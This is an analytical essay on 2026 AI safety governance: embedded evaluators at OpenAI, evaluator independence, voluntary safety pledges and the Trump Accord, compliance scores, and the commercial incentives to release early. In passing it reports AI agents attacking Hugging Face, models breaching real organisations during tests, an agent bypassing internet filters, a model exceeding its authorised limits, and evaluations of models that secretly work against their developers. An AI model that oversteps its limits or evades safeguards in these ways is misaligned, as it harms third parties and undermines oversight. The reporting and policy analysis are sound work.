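On 22 September OpenAI published principles for outside assessors. According to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026), they include time to fix problems before findings are published. This delay makes sense for a security flaw that criminals could exploit, but less sense for a finding that the company broke its own rules, because withholding that finding doesn't make anyone safer.

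In November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations. The terms in the table come from announcements by two evaluators, Apollo Research (*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026) and Transluce (*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*), and from terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| Evaluator | What it studies | Access | Notable limit |
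|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months, with selected models, training data and monitoring records | Cannot publish what employees say unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |
| Transluce | How good OpenAI's own alignment tests are | Six weeks from early December, with a handful of models, including at least one internal one | Cannot publish results about internal-only models |
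| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, a stage of training that rewards a model for success | Versions of the model from that run, and records of its behaviour | Covers only that run in its first phase, less than METR had proposed |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish some findings |

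OpenAI has not yet kept Altman's promise. The clearest evidence is that Transluce describes its access as "not comparable" to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, points out that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She says in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, so a worried engineer is unlikely to speak freely.

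OpenAI replied that the industry has no standards for this work yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It added that assessors can ask to speak to more staff. AI companies also fear that evaluators will take their secrets to rivals. This is a fair reason to vet evaluators and keep data on company devices, but a much weaker reason to limit conversations. OpenAI's employees also know its secrets and sometimes leave for competitors, yet the company lets them talk to each other.

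Mowshowitz welcomes the assessments because he sees good evaluators doing valuable work that nobody forced OpenAI to allow. But he observes that none of the assessments covers whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. More access would not fill this gap. Apollo, for example, might establish that a model tried to deceive its developers and still not check whether staff held the safety review they were supposed to hold.

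OpenAI's main concession is to let evaluators say more about the limits on their work, so that readers can discount a report for what is missing. Transluce will report which requests for access OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its own conclusions. Apollo has agreed that OpenAI may remove confidential information but may not remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. In the July pilot, evaluators could not disclose that OpenAI had made cuts.

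Under the arrangement with Transluce, an outside finding could also lead to a halted release. Transluce's complete findings will go to the OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, which can stop a release, and Transluce can take complaints there too. The committee therefore doesn't have to rely on managers to tell it what evaluators found.

### Whether evaluators are independent

METR and Transluce reduce concerns about financial influence by refusing payment for this work, but both still depend on OpenAI for computing. In the Hugging Face investigation alone, METR and Redwood used roughly $400,000 of credits that OpenAI had provided. Goodfire's position is more awkward. Mowshowitz thinks its assessment looks a lot like contract work, and he cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Turning down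 that much money is some evidence of independence, but Goodfire may one day want a buyer or a large customer, which gives it a reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI.

Evaluators find it harder to do without access than without money. METR assessed models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen without the companies' involvement, according to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. It could do so because anyone can download those models. For a closed model, evaluators need the developer's permission, and the developer could refuse them access next year if it dislikes this year's report. The Frontier Model Forum says that few outside organisations can do rigorous and secure assessments. This scarcity gives respected evaluators some bargaining power, because after an embarrassing incident a company needs an evaluator that people trust. But that power is greatest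 just after a scandal and probably fades as attention moves on.

Goodwill matters inside the company too. Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI had recently fired three safety researchers, ostensibly for sharing information inappropriately during an outside collaboration on safety. All three were closely involved in METR's Hugging Face work and saw the November terms as a retreat from Altman's pledge. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalled watching outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access and asking colleagues why they had to, given what Altman had promised. Even if OpenAI had good grounds for the dismissals, the remaining employees could reasonably conclude that it is safer to tell an evaluator too little than too much.

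Dan Hendrycks, who directs the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, goes further, claiming that Anthropic has nearly captured the groups meant to hold it to account. He has advised xAI, a competitor of Anthropic, so he has an interest of his own. But capture doesn't require bribery or even conscious favouritism. AI safety is a small field, and METR grew out of the research centre founded by Paul Christiano, a former Anthropic trustee. Evaluators who share Anthropic's outlook may test its models strictly without questioning its premise that careful companies should be building such models. Someone who regards Anthropic as the most responsible developer may also hesitate to publish a finding that would mostly help its rivals.

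Several evaluators refuse fees and publish the conditions they work under, which is a decent answer to concerns about money and secrecy. Wijk and colleagues also spent a good part of their report explaining why readers should doubt it, which captured investigators would be unlikely to do. However, that report was about OpenAI, and the critical pilot review was of OpenAI's monitoring. They show that these organisations will embarrass a developer, but not that they would treat Anthropic the same way. "Nearly captured" is still a stronger claim than the public evidence supports, although evaluators plainly depend on the companies they assess.

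### Making evaluators harder to choose and easier to believe

A company that can choose its evaluator can pick a lenient one. Evaluators know this, so even an honest one has a reason to be lenient if it wants more work. Anthropic has proposed rating evaluators and assigning them to developers. A lenient evaluator would then get no extra work from the companies it pleased.

The difficult part is rating the evaluators, because catastrophes are too rare to show whose warnings were right. A better method would be to give evaluators a model with deliberately hidden faults and count how many they find. Ratings based on developers' satisfaction would bring back the original problem. It also matters who rates and assigns the evaluators. If SAFA, the industry's planned standards body, assigned evaluators as well as certifying auditors, the largest developers would have a say over their own examiners.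 The small number of evaluators would also weaken any such scheme, since each would know that it was likely to work with the same few companies again.

Governments could do the assessments themselves. The Institute for Security and Technology, commenting on a policy framework that relies on private assessors, notes that there are only about five frontier labs and suggests that a government-run system could be faster and more independent at that scale. CAISI's work on ChatGPT Agent suggests that public testers can be good enough. They would be independent of the companies but not of politicians, and an administration that wants a favored domestic company to succeed might not welcome a damning report. Government could instead assign private evaluators and pay them from a fee on every developer. Evaluators would then not depend on the companies they assess for payment, and government would not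 need a large new agency.

Even a strict evaluator assigned to OpenAI would learn little if OpenAI decided which models, records and people it could consult. METR has proposed that evaluators of unreleased models should ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to what an employee studying similar questions would have. An easier first step would be to require every evaluator to publish the requests that a developer refused. Transluce plans to do this and to document its working conditions using a standard form from the AI Evaluator Forum. If other evaluators used the same form, readers could see which developers restricted evaluators the most.

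Even an evaluator with full access needs someone to act on what it finds. If Transluce told the Safety and Security Committee that OpenAI's alignment tests were missing serious deception, the committee could do nothing. Transluce could not then tell the public about any evidence from an unreleased model.

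## Public safety pledges and how far they have been kept

Outsiders who cannot read an evaluator's findings can still ask whether a company has kept its public promises. Between July 2023 and November 2026, frontier developers signed four major safety pledges alongside governments.

A joint pledge lets outsiders compare companies, because all the signatories agreed to the same text. A company can rewrite its own safety framework, as Anthropic did when it dropped its promise to pause, but it can't rewrite a pledge that its rivals have also signed. The signatories are also publicly known, so a company that breaks the pledge risks embarrassment in front of customers, staff and officials.

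A company faces that risk only if somebody can tell that it broke its word. Companies with very different businesses have to agree on the text, which tends to make it vague. Nobody has announced a penalty for breaching any of the four pledges.

| Pledge | Signatories | Main duties | Deadlines | Checks | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, July 2023 | Seven companies at first, 16 by July 2024 | Eight commitments, including testing models for dangers, sharing information about risks, protecting unreleased models from theft and labelling AI-generated audio and images | None; they last until regulation covers the same issues | None | None |
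| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | 16 companies at first, 20 later | Publish a safety framework, set limits on risk, and hold back a model if safeguards cannot keep it within them | Framework due by the Paris summit of February 2025 | None beyond what companies publish | None |
| 2026 Accord, September 2026 | Six companies and President Trump | Internal controls, an internal team, an external auditor and a board committee | None in the text; officials and companies later set dates of 31 December 2026 and 31 January 2027 | Auditors and committees that each company chooses | None |
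| Paris call for AI safety and security, November 2026 | Ten companies and six governments | Allow some independent testing, give early warnings, shut down systems that go wrong, follow common technical standards | None reported | Some independent testing | None reported |

A small change in a pledge's wording can determine which models it covers. In the White House's *Ensuring Safe Secure and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the text of the July 2023 commitments, promises about particular models applied only to models more powerful overall than any then released, so they did not cover a new model that merely matched the best on the market. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* that when eight more companies signed that September, the White House changed the test to models more powerful than the signatory's own best.

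Pledges can also weaken when the government that asked for them leaves office. After Donald Trump won the 2024 election, reporters asked all 16 signatories whether they would keep their promises to President Biden. Only some explicitly said yes, and Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment, according to FedScoop's *Where Biden's voluntary AI commitments go from here*. Nobody withdrew the commitments, but a company could stop following them without announcing it.

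The Paris call contains perhaps the boldest promise of the four, that companies will shut down their systems when things go badly wrong. BetaKit reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Mistral and Cohere signed it, along with the governments of Canada, France, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain. Google, Meta and the American and Chinese governments did not. It is not yet clear how anyone will enforce the call, and a company that kept its promise by shutting down a profitable system would lose a lot of money while Google kept running a similar one.

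### What six companies agreed at the White House

President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the 2026 Accord on 29 September. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* gives its formal title as the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. The accord fits on one page, and The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes most of it.

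The signatories agreed on four layers of control:

- **Internal controls.** Each company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release. It looks especially for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and it makes sure that models do not hack into systems.
- **An internal team.** Staff check that this monitoring works and that someone fixes any faults.
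- **An external auditor.** An independent auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of whether the controls work.
- **A board committee.** Independent directors receive reports from the internal teams and the outside auditor, and ensure that the company fixes the problems.

Suppose a model escapes from its test environment and nobody notices for two days. The company's monitoring should have raised an alarm, so the internal team has to find out why it didn't. The auditor can judge whether the team's explanation is right, and the committee can insist on a repair if managers would rather move on to the next launch.

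The last step is probably the hardest. Duball relays a New York Times report that OpenAI ignored staff concerns about the security of its models months before the attack on Hugging Face. If the report is right, a board committee with the power to stop a release is not enough to ensure that managers act on such concerns, since OpenAI already had one.

The companies describe these layers in soft language. In Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a former official at CFIUS, the US government committee that reviews foreign investments for security risks, objects to the phrase "we believe each company should implement" the four layers. Government lawyers would strike out "believe" and "should", because nobody could prove a breach. The official found the word "will" only in the companies' promise to meet regularly and establish standards.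 This reading is slightly harsh, since the signatories also write that their companies are "committed to doing this" whether or not anyone requires it, although they have not yet defined the controls.

The companies became more specific on 3 December, when they met administration officials to discuss putting the Accord into practice. CNA (2026) reports that they agreed to form their internal teams, hire external auditors and announce a process for introducing internal controls by 31 December. They committed to having minimum standards for those controls in place by 31 January 2027. The board committee has the weakest deadline, as companies "will aim to" have it meet by 31 January to review compliance.

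These dates make the Accord easier to check, because a company either has or hasn't hired an auditor by New Year. Oddly, though, companies are to hire their auditors a month before the minimum standards have to exist, and they can meet the December deadline for controls by announcing a process. The companies also set the standards themselves, unlike in financial auditing. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the Accord establishes neither a common government-appointed auditor nor a single method of testing. Each company could therefore hire a different auditor to check different things.

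The government has given itself a rather small role. In June Trump ordered a voluntary scheme for officials to examine frontier models before their release, and Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) presents the Accord as a move in the other direction. On 4 October he announced a Super Intelligence Force of senior officials, which will coordinate federal AI policy and report on the technology's risks and opportunities within 120 days. The report is due at the start of February, just after the last milestone, so it would be a natural place to record which companies had met the deadlines, although this is not part of the force's announced task. Trump called the Accord "morally binding". Duball noticed that Trump's list of agencies that would deal with misuse of AI left out the Federal Trade Commission, which can punish some broken promises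 as deception.

### Critics and defenders of the Accord

Gary Marcus, a psychologist and persistent critic of generative AI, reads the Accord as the companies agreeing not to be regulated or give the public a voice, and then asking for trust. He is right about the public, who have no part in any of the four layers. He is less fair about regulation, because the signatories wrote that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". However, that sentence doesn't commit them to anything, and Trump still opposes federal legislation.

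Marcus also complains that the companies left out any mention of slowing down, which Amodei had called for and Altman had endorsed two weeks earlier. The omission is serious because engineers need time to fix a model once monitoring shows that it is misbehaving, and a company racing its rivals has little time to spare. Amodei said after the meeting that how to address the risks was "still under discussion", according to AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*.

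Kimberlee Weatherall, a law professor at the University of Sydney, called the Accord "deeply unimpressive" because it lets companies define safety on their own terms and sets no consequences for a breach. Nautilus reports her reaction alongside that of Luiza Jarovsky, a specialist in AI governance, who said the Accord leaves "alignment" and "robust internal controls" undefined and offers no way to measure them. *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* (Wheeler, 2026) makes much the same complaint, that companies remain free to decide the scope and scale of their own oversight. The December milestones address very little of this, because they set a deadline for companies to have minimum standards without specifying what those standards must contain.

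In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, published by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Londono (2026) calls the Accord a positive step in many ways and a path towards a standard for self-regulation, but thinks it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. His praise has a reasonable basis, since nobody yet knows the best way to audit an AI company, and voluntary audits, like voluntary safety frameworks, can serve as a trial before legislators write a law. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, told AP that companies need room to innovate in safety as well as in capability. Mark Zuckerberg, who signed for Meta, described the Accord as "a start".

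How much the Accord adds depends on the company. AP points out that the signatories were already taking some of the steps in it or had promised to. OpenAI and Anthropic already have board safety committees and outside evaluators. xAI has nothing comparable, so an independent committee and an outside auditor could change a good deal there, provided the company doesn't pick a lenient auditor.

A trial period is also useful only if somebody compares the results at the end. In February, officials could ask each company what its auditor examined and what the company had to fix, and publish the answers. Without something like this, the six companies' results will stay private, and legislators will know little more than they did in September.

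### Scores on the White House commitments

Companies have had much longer to carry out the 2023 pledge, and Wang and colleagues checked how far all 16 signatories had kept it. They broke its eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, each using wording from the text, such as whether a company had invited outsiders to attack its models and whether it rewarded people who reported flaws. A company scored a point only if it had published evidence by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored every company and agreed on about three-quarters of the 480 answers, and the whole team then discussed the rest.

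The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Apple scored lowest with 13%, though it signed about a year after the others and had only a few months before the cut-off.

Companies did worst on protecting model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model. A thief who copies them can run the model without its developer's safeguards. The average score on this commitment was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero. (The study also gives an average of 22.9%, but 17% fits the individual company scores.) Only Anthropic disclosed a programme for detecting insider threats.

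These low scores have an innocent explanation, at least in part. A company that describes its defences in detail may help a thief get past them, and the signatories never promised to publish such details. Wang and colleagues accept this but reply that at least one company met each security question, so the others could probably say more without putting their models at risk.

Some of the high scores need just as much caution. Companies averaged 92% on labelling AI-generated audio and images, but half of them made no models that produce either and got most of the credit automatically. The eight that did make such models averaged 84%. The researchers also gave Meta the point for protecting children because it worked with child-safety organisations, even though the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. They consistently credited any constructive step,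 and the commitment's wording, "protecting children", was too vague to give them much guidance.

Every company reported what its models could do, which also helps sell those models. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government, and only Google and Inflection showed that they had given their trust and safety teams real authority. None did enough to help the public understand AI. This suggests that signatories were most willing to do what already suited them, though the study can't establish their motives.

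Wang and colleagues recommend more precise promises, public evidence of compliance, and duties that fit each company's business. The third recommendation also applies to the Accord, because Nvidia, which mainly sells the chips other companies use to train their models, signed the same text as OpenAI.

### The Seoul deadline

In Seoul, companies agreed to publish safety frameworks by the next AI summit, which took place in Paris in February 2025. Outsiders could check whether they met this deadline. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had already published theirs before they signed. Naver and Magic followed later in 2024, and Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, Cohere, G42 and Nvidia published around the time of the summit. xAI offered only a draft.

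Stelling and colleagues later scored the frameworks of those twelve companies. A little over half of the 20 signatories therefore met the deadline or came close, while others, including IBM, Samsung and Mistral, did not. That is a mediocre record, given that publishing a document is about the easiest thing a safety pledge could require. The pledge still changed behaviour. Several companies published their first framework within weeks of the deadline, and it is hard to believe that the timing was a coincidence.

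Developers that missed the deadline seem to have faced few consequences. Z.ai, a Chinese developer that signed in Seoul under the name Zhipu, still had no published framework in mid-2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The institute was still urging Mistral to publish a full framework. A few months later, Mistral signed the Paris call, which has a longer list of duties.

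In Seoul, each signatory company promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risks below the limits it had set. By July 2026, the Future of Life Institute had found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause on their own, in some cases by making them depend on what competitors did. This is hard to reconcile with the spirit of the Seoul text, which makes no exception for a company whose rivals carry on. But the companies may not have broken the letter of the text, because each signatory sets its own risk limits and can raise one it finds inconvenient.

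### Grades in the AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute grades companies' wider safety practices about twice a year. For its *AI Safety Index* (2025), published in December, staff gathered evidence on eight companies under 35 headings in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety (preparation for AI that people might lose control of), governance, and information sharing. They used public documents and a survey that five of the companies answered. Eight outside experts then gave letter grades in the areas they knew best, deciding for themselves which evidence mattered most. The institute averaged the grades on the American scale, where an A is worth 4 points and an F is worth none.

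The summer 2026 edition used much the same method, with seven experts, nine companies and 37 headings.

| Company | December 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.67) | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | C+ (2.31) | C (2.28) |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.08) | C (2.01) |
| Meta | D (1.10) | D+ (1.32) |
| Z.ai | D (1.12) | D- (0.88) |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.98) | D- (0.87) |
| xAI | D (1.17) | F (0.65) |
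| DeepSeek | D (1.02) | F (0.47) |
| Mistral | Not graded | F (0.33) |

OpenAI's grade fell from C+ to C because its score dropped by 0.03 of a point, which is too little to be meaningful. Between editions, two experts left the panel, one joined, and the institute added headings on safety incidents and military work, so a company's score could have shifted slightly even if its practices had not changed. The falls at xAI and DeepSeek are larger and harder to explain this way. Existential safety was the weakest area in both editions, and no company averaged above D+ in it.

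Only Meta improved. It had published a fuller safety framework, but it had also answered the institute's survey, which it hadn't done in December. xAI answered in December but not in the summer. The experts had more serious complaints about xAI than the missing survey, including that they saw no evidence of a meaningful safety team. Still, part of the change at both companies was in how much they told the institute.

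The institute campaigns for restrictions on AI development, so it is not a neutral observer. It organised a well-known open letter in 2023 that called for a pause in training the most powerful models, and in October 2025 it launched a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely. Under one heading, the index records whether a company has endorsed calls for such a ban. A company trying to build superintelligence could hardly endorse one without promising to give up its main project. Some of the experts are also campaigners. Sneha Revanur, for example, runs Encode, a youth organisation that advocates AI regulation.

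This probably makes the grades harsher than a panel of industry engineers would have given, but it doesn't explain the order of the companies. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google also took the top three places in the White House study, whose authors work at universities. This agreement is limited evidence for the ranking, though, because both sets of researchers relied heavily on what companies publish. The index also takes its headings on safety frameworks from SaferAI, the group behind the study of twelve frameworks, so the index and that study are not independent of each other.

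### Disclosure and actual risk

All these scores mostly measure disclosure. Wang and colleagues gave no credit for anything a company did in private, and the Future of Life Institute has to assume that official reports are truthful because it cannot check them. A careful company that publishes little can therefore score badly, as was also true of the scores for the twelve frameworks.

Disclosure is valuable in itself because outsiders can criticise only the tests they know about. But the public becomes safer only if the company fixes what the test found or holds the model back. In the summer 2026 index, OpenAI led on risk assessment, partly because it ran a broad range of tests. The institute published that result in July, the same month that agents in one of OpenAI's tests attacked Hugging Face. A company can therefore earn the best grade for assessing risk while failing to contain the models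 it is assessing. The tests still have value. A company that runs more tests has more chances for one to go wrong, and it may also discover and report more of its own failures.

The effect of the pledges themselves is even harder to determine. FedScoop observed that companies may have done what they promised for reasons other than the White House pledge. In the study of that pledge, the first companies to sign scored 69% on average, against 45% for those that joined two months later, but careful companies may have been quicker to sign. Wang and colleagues suggest that signatories report publicly after six months on what they did for each commitment, which would help outsiders judge whether anything had changed.

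Figures on failures would be more informative. A company could report how often its models broke out of a test environment, how long staff took to notice, and how many serious flaws it had left unfixed for more than a month. Every company would have to count these in the same way, and an auditor would have to check the numbers. Otherwise, the most honest company might look like the most dangerous. The Accord's milestones include none of these figures. In January, outsiders should be able to find out whether each company has hired an auditor, but they may not learn what the auditor found.

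## Profit and competition as reasons for doubt

A frontier developer that reports every failure honestly may still have a financial reason to launch a model too early. It bears the full cost of a delay, because it keeps paying its engineers while customers switch to competitors, but if it launches and the model helps criminals shut down a hospital, most of the loss falls on the patients and the hospital.

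This objection holds even if no one is greedy or dishonest. An executive can care about safety, estimate the danger correctly and still find that the company does better by going ahead.

### A worked example

Suppose that delaying a model for more testing would cost a company 5 and cut the chance of an accident from 2% to 1%. Suppose also that an accident would cost society 1,000, including 100 that the company itself would lose. The lower risk is worth 10 to society (1% of 1,000). It is worth only 1 to the company, which counts only its own losses, and that is less than the 5 it would spend on the delay.

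| | Society | The company | The company, if a rival will not wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of the lower risk | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| Cost of delay | 5 | 5 | 12 |
| Net result of waiting | Gain of 5 | Loss of 4 | Loss of 11 |

The company therefore releases the model, although society would be better off if it waited. The company benefits from waiting only if something else, such as its reputation or a penalty for early release, adds more than 4 to the value of waiting. If a rival refuses to wait and takes some of its customers, delay costs the company 12, and the added value must exceed 11. Society doesn't lose the extra 7 that the company loses, because the rival gains it.

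An agreement with the rival to wait would reduce this problem but not solve it. If both companies wait, neither loses customers to the other, and the cost of delay falls back to 5. But the lower risk is still worth only 1 to each company, so both would rather release. A monopolist would also have this problem, though competition makes it worse.

Making companies pay for accidents has a similar limit. A company that had to pay for all the harm would count the full 10 and wait if delay cost 5, but it would still release if delay cost 12. A company also can't pay more than it owns, so the threat of a lawsuit deters less when the possible disaster is extremely large.

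The result depends mostly on how little of the harm the company bears. If it bore more than half, it would profit from waiting even without a penalty. Better testing would matter less, because even eliminating the 2% risk would be worth only 2 to the company.

The example makes two other assumptions that favour the critics. It leaves out what the public loses while waiting for a useful model. If that loss came to more than 5, early release would be better for society as well, and the loss could be large if Amodei is right that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. The example also assumes that the rival's model would not cause the same accident. If it would, a delay by one company would not protect anyone.

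### Reasons a company might wait anyway

Developers can reply that the missing 4 already exists, for example because a disaster might cost a company far more in lost trust than in damages. That is plausible when a failure is spectacular and people can trace it to one company, but less so when a criminal gets help from a chatbot and never reveals which one.

Customers may also reward safety. Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025) relays Amodei's argument that businesses want models they can easily control and understand, and that the world needs such models to avoid disaster. He is right about some dangers. A bank will pay for an assistant that follows its instructions. But it has little reason to pay for safeguards that stop strangers from making a weapon, and it may find them annoying. Customers tolerate such safeguards more than they demand them. For example, when Anthropic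 released Claude Fable 5 in June, it sent sensitive cybersecurity requests to a weaker model. It said that this affected fewer than 5% of sessions, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks*.

Staff can put pressure on developers by leaving. Fortune (2026) counts at least five notable safety-motivated departures or mass statements at frontier developers since 2023, including the resignation of Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, in May 2024. The threat of departures seems to have some effect. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (2026) describes Amodei's September essay on slowing down as a response to Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic, although Amodei gives other reasons.

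Coxon's account suggests that committed staff can also push a company to go faster. According to Fortune (2026), he wrote that people at Anthropic understand the risks well but are "locked in a race to get there first" because they think no rival will act as responsibly. An employee who believes this has both a moral and a financial reason to help Anthropic win.

Amodei's most ambitious reply is that competition can improve safety. He accepts that commercial pressure can cause a race to the bottom, in which companies cut corners because their rivals do. But he thinks one company's good practice can also push others to match it, which he calls a "Race to the Top". In his November essay, he says rivals can adopt the safety techniques a company publishes or copy the practices that help it recruit staff. He adds that published analyses of risk can help the public oversee the whole industry.

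Embedded evaluators are probably the best example from 2026. Altman quickly matched Anthropic's promise to give them employee-level access, though no law required it. Matching a rival's promise is easier than carrying it out, and Mowshowitz's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* concludes that neither company has fully kept the commitment.

By July, however, Anthropic and three of its rivals had weakened or abandoned their promises to pause. Working with an evaluator takes staff time and means giving up some secrecy, but a company that pauses may lose its lead. So far, the race to the top has worked less well for practices that require large sacrifices, which are the ones the objection is about.

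Mowshowitz also doubts that the bargain is worth it. By competing at the frontier, Anthropic pushes its rivals to build faster as well as more carefully, and he considers even Anthropic's standard of care badly inadequate. Amodei says in a footnote that a company behind the frontier can still influence others, but less. The strategy therefore depends on the extra influence being worth the extra speed, and nobody has a good way to measure that.

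Amodei does have evidence that Anthropic will sometimes act against its commercial interests. He says it has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. The National reports that in November the company was still in a legal battle with the White House, which wanted it to remove some restrictions on the Defence Department's use of its models. Fighting an important customer is expensive, but that dispute is about how a buyer may use a model, so it is weak evidence of whether Anthropic would hold one back while a rival moved ahead.

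### The pauses of August and September 2026

In late summer, OpenAI and Anthropic interrupted valuable work several times without any known order from a government or court.

| Decision | Trigger | What the company gave up | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI pauses some training, August | Its agents' attack on Hugging Face | Training meant to prepare its latest models for release, and an earlier start to its largest planned run | Two weeks for the training; the large run stayed on hold until 28 August |
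| Anthropic pauses riskier training environments, August | Followed break-ins by its models during tests | Some training, and cyber tests by outsiders | Several weeks |
| OpenAI pauses more work on its most capable models, September | An agent that got round limits on internet access | Training, testing and use involving tools | No end date announced |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra, September | Internal safety tests | A public release planned for October | No new date reported |

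Anthropic's pause came after an embarrassing disclosure. On 30 July it said its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). A month later, Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had stopped the outside cyber tests and paused its higher-risk training environments, the simulated settings in which models practise tasks.

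Accounts of OpenAI's September pause differ on the cause. Press Trust of India, in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), attributes it to an agent in training that bypassed a filter on 20 September and consulted an outside chatbot. AP links the pause to incidents over the summer in which agents probed US government websites. OpenAI said it would resume training once it was confident in additional safeguards, which left the company to decide when the safeguards were sufficient.

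These decisions count against the crudest version of the objection, that a company will always keep going. They still fit the worked example fairly well, because the example is about a company that has not yet had an accident, and most of these decisions came after something had already gone wrong. An incident makes another look more likely, and a company that ignored such an obvious warning would suffer much more from a second one. Waiting then becomes worth more to the company, perhaps enough to cover the cost.

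The August pauses may also have hurt the two leading developers less because both interrupted work at around the same time. Neither gave the other as large an advantage as it would have by stopping alone. Outsiders can only guess how much money any of the pauses cost. Existing products stayed on sale, so the main loss was probably time on future models.

The shelved release is stronger evidence of restraint, because OpenAI acted before the public could use the model. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) says that GPT-6.1 Astra did not reliably stay within its authorised limits. OpenAI gave up a launch during a close race with competitors. But customers would also notice this fault, since few businesses want an agent that exceeds its instructions. Shelving a model that pleased its buyers and endangered only other people would be stronger evidence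 still.

### The case for slowing down together

A company that pauses by itself can restart whenever its rivals get too far ahead. In his September essay, Amodei argues for a more lasting slowdown. He thinks slowing down made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of stronger ones. He now believes an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers use the time well.

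He changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up its own development and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He worries that within six to twelve months a more capable group of agents with similar faults could take over the internet through a network of hijacked computers. The damage might reach hundreds of billions of dollars.

Amodei proposes embedded evaluators, common limits on the pace of progress among companies in democracies, and coordination with authoritarian governments. He says the common limits require industry-wide coordination, and he wants developers to gain time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". In the worked example, this would lower the cost of waiting from 12 to 5.

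That still leaves each company 4 short, so a voluntary agreement to slow down would be fragile even if competition law allowed it. Amodei's November essay goes further and outlines a law that would include embedded evaluators, risk assessments, testing and auditing, "speed limits" on AI that improves itself, and rules on how fast frontier AI advances. Mowshowitz quotes him as writing that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution". Amodei also wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they complied with the law.

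On 28 July, employees of frontier developers published "Pacing the Frontier", a statement in which they asked the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that ever became necessary, according to Fortune (2026). More than 1,200 people signed, including Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. They warned of a real risk that AI would advance faster than people's ability to understand or control it, as quoted in The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*.

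Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that the signatories turned to the government because, in their view, "intense competitive pressure" stops any one developer from slowing down alone. The prisoner's dilemma is a problem in game theory in which two people who each act in their own interest both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. The signatories, as employees who see the pressure from inside, were therefore confirming part of the critics' case.

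The statement was less of a staff revolt than it might appear. Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape its wording, and Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, notes that both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. Even so, nearly a quarter of the first 1,134 signatories signed anonymously, according to a copy of the list saved that day by akrolsmir (2026) in *Pacing the Frontier*. Some may value their privacy, but others may have worried about being named. Zuckerberg was not persuaded, and on the day his chief scientist signed, he complained that rival developers' discourse was "overwhelmingly filled with doom".

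Anthropic has said it would probably slow down or temporarily pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. Lawfare points out that it is unusual for a market leader to make such an offer about its most lucrative products. But the offer requires little of Anthropic until someone finds a way to verify that the others have slowed down. If Chinese developers count as near the frontier, Anthropic may never have to act on it.

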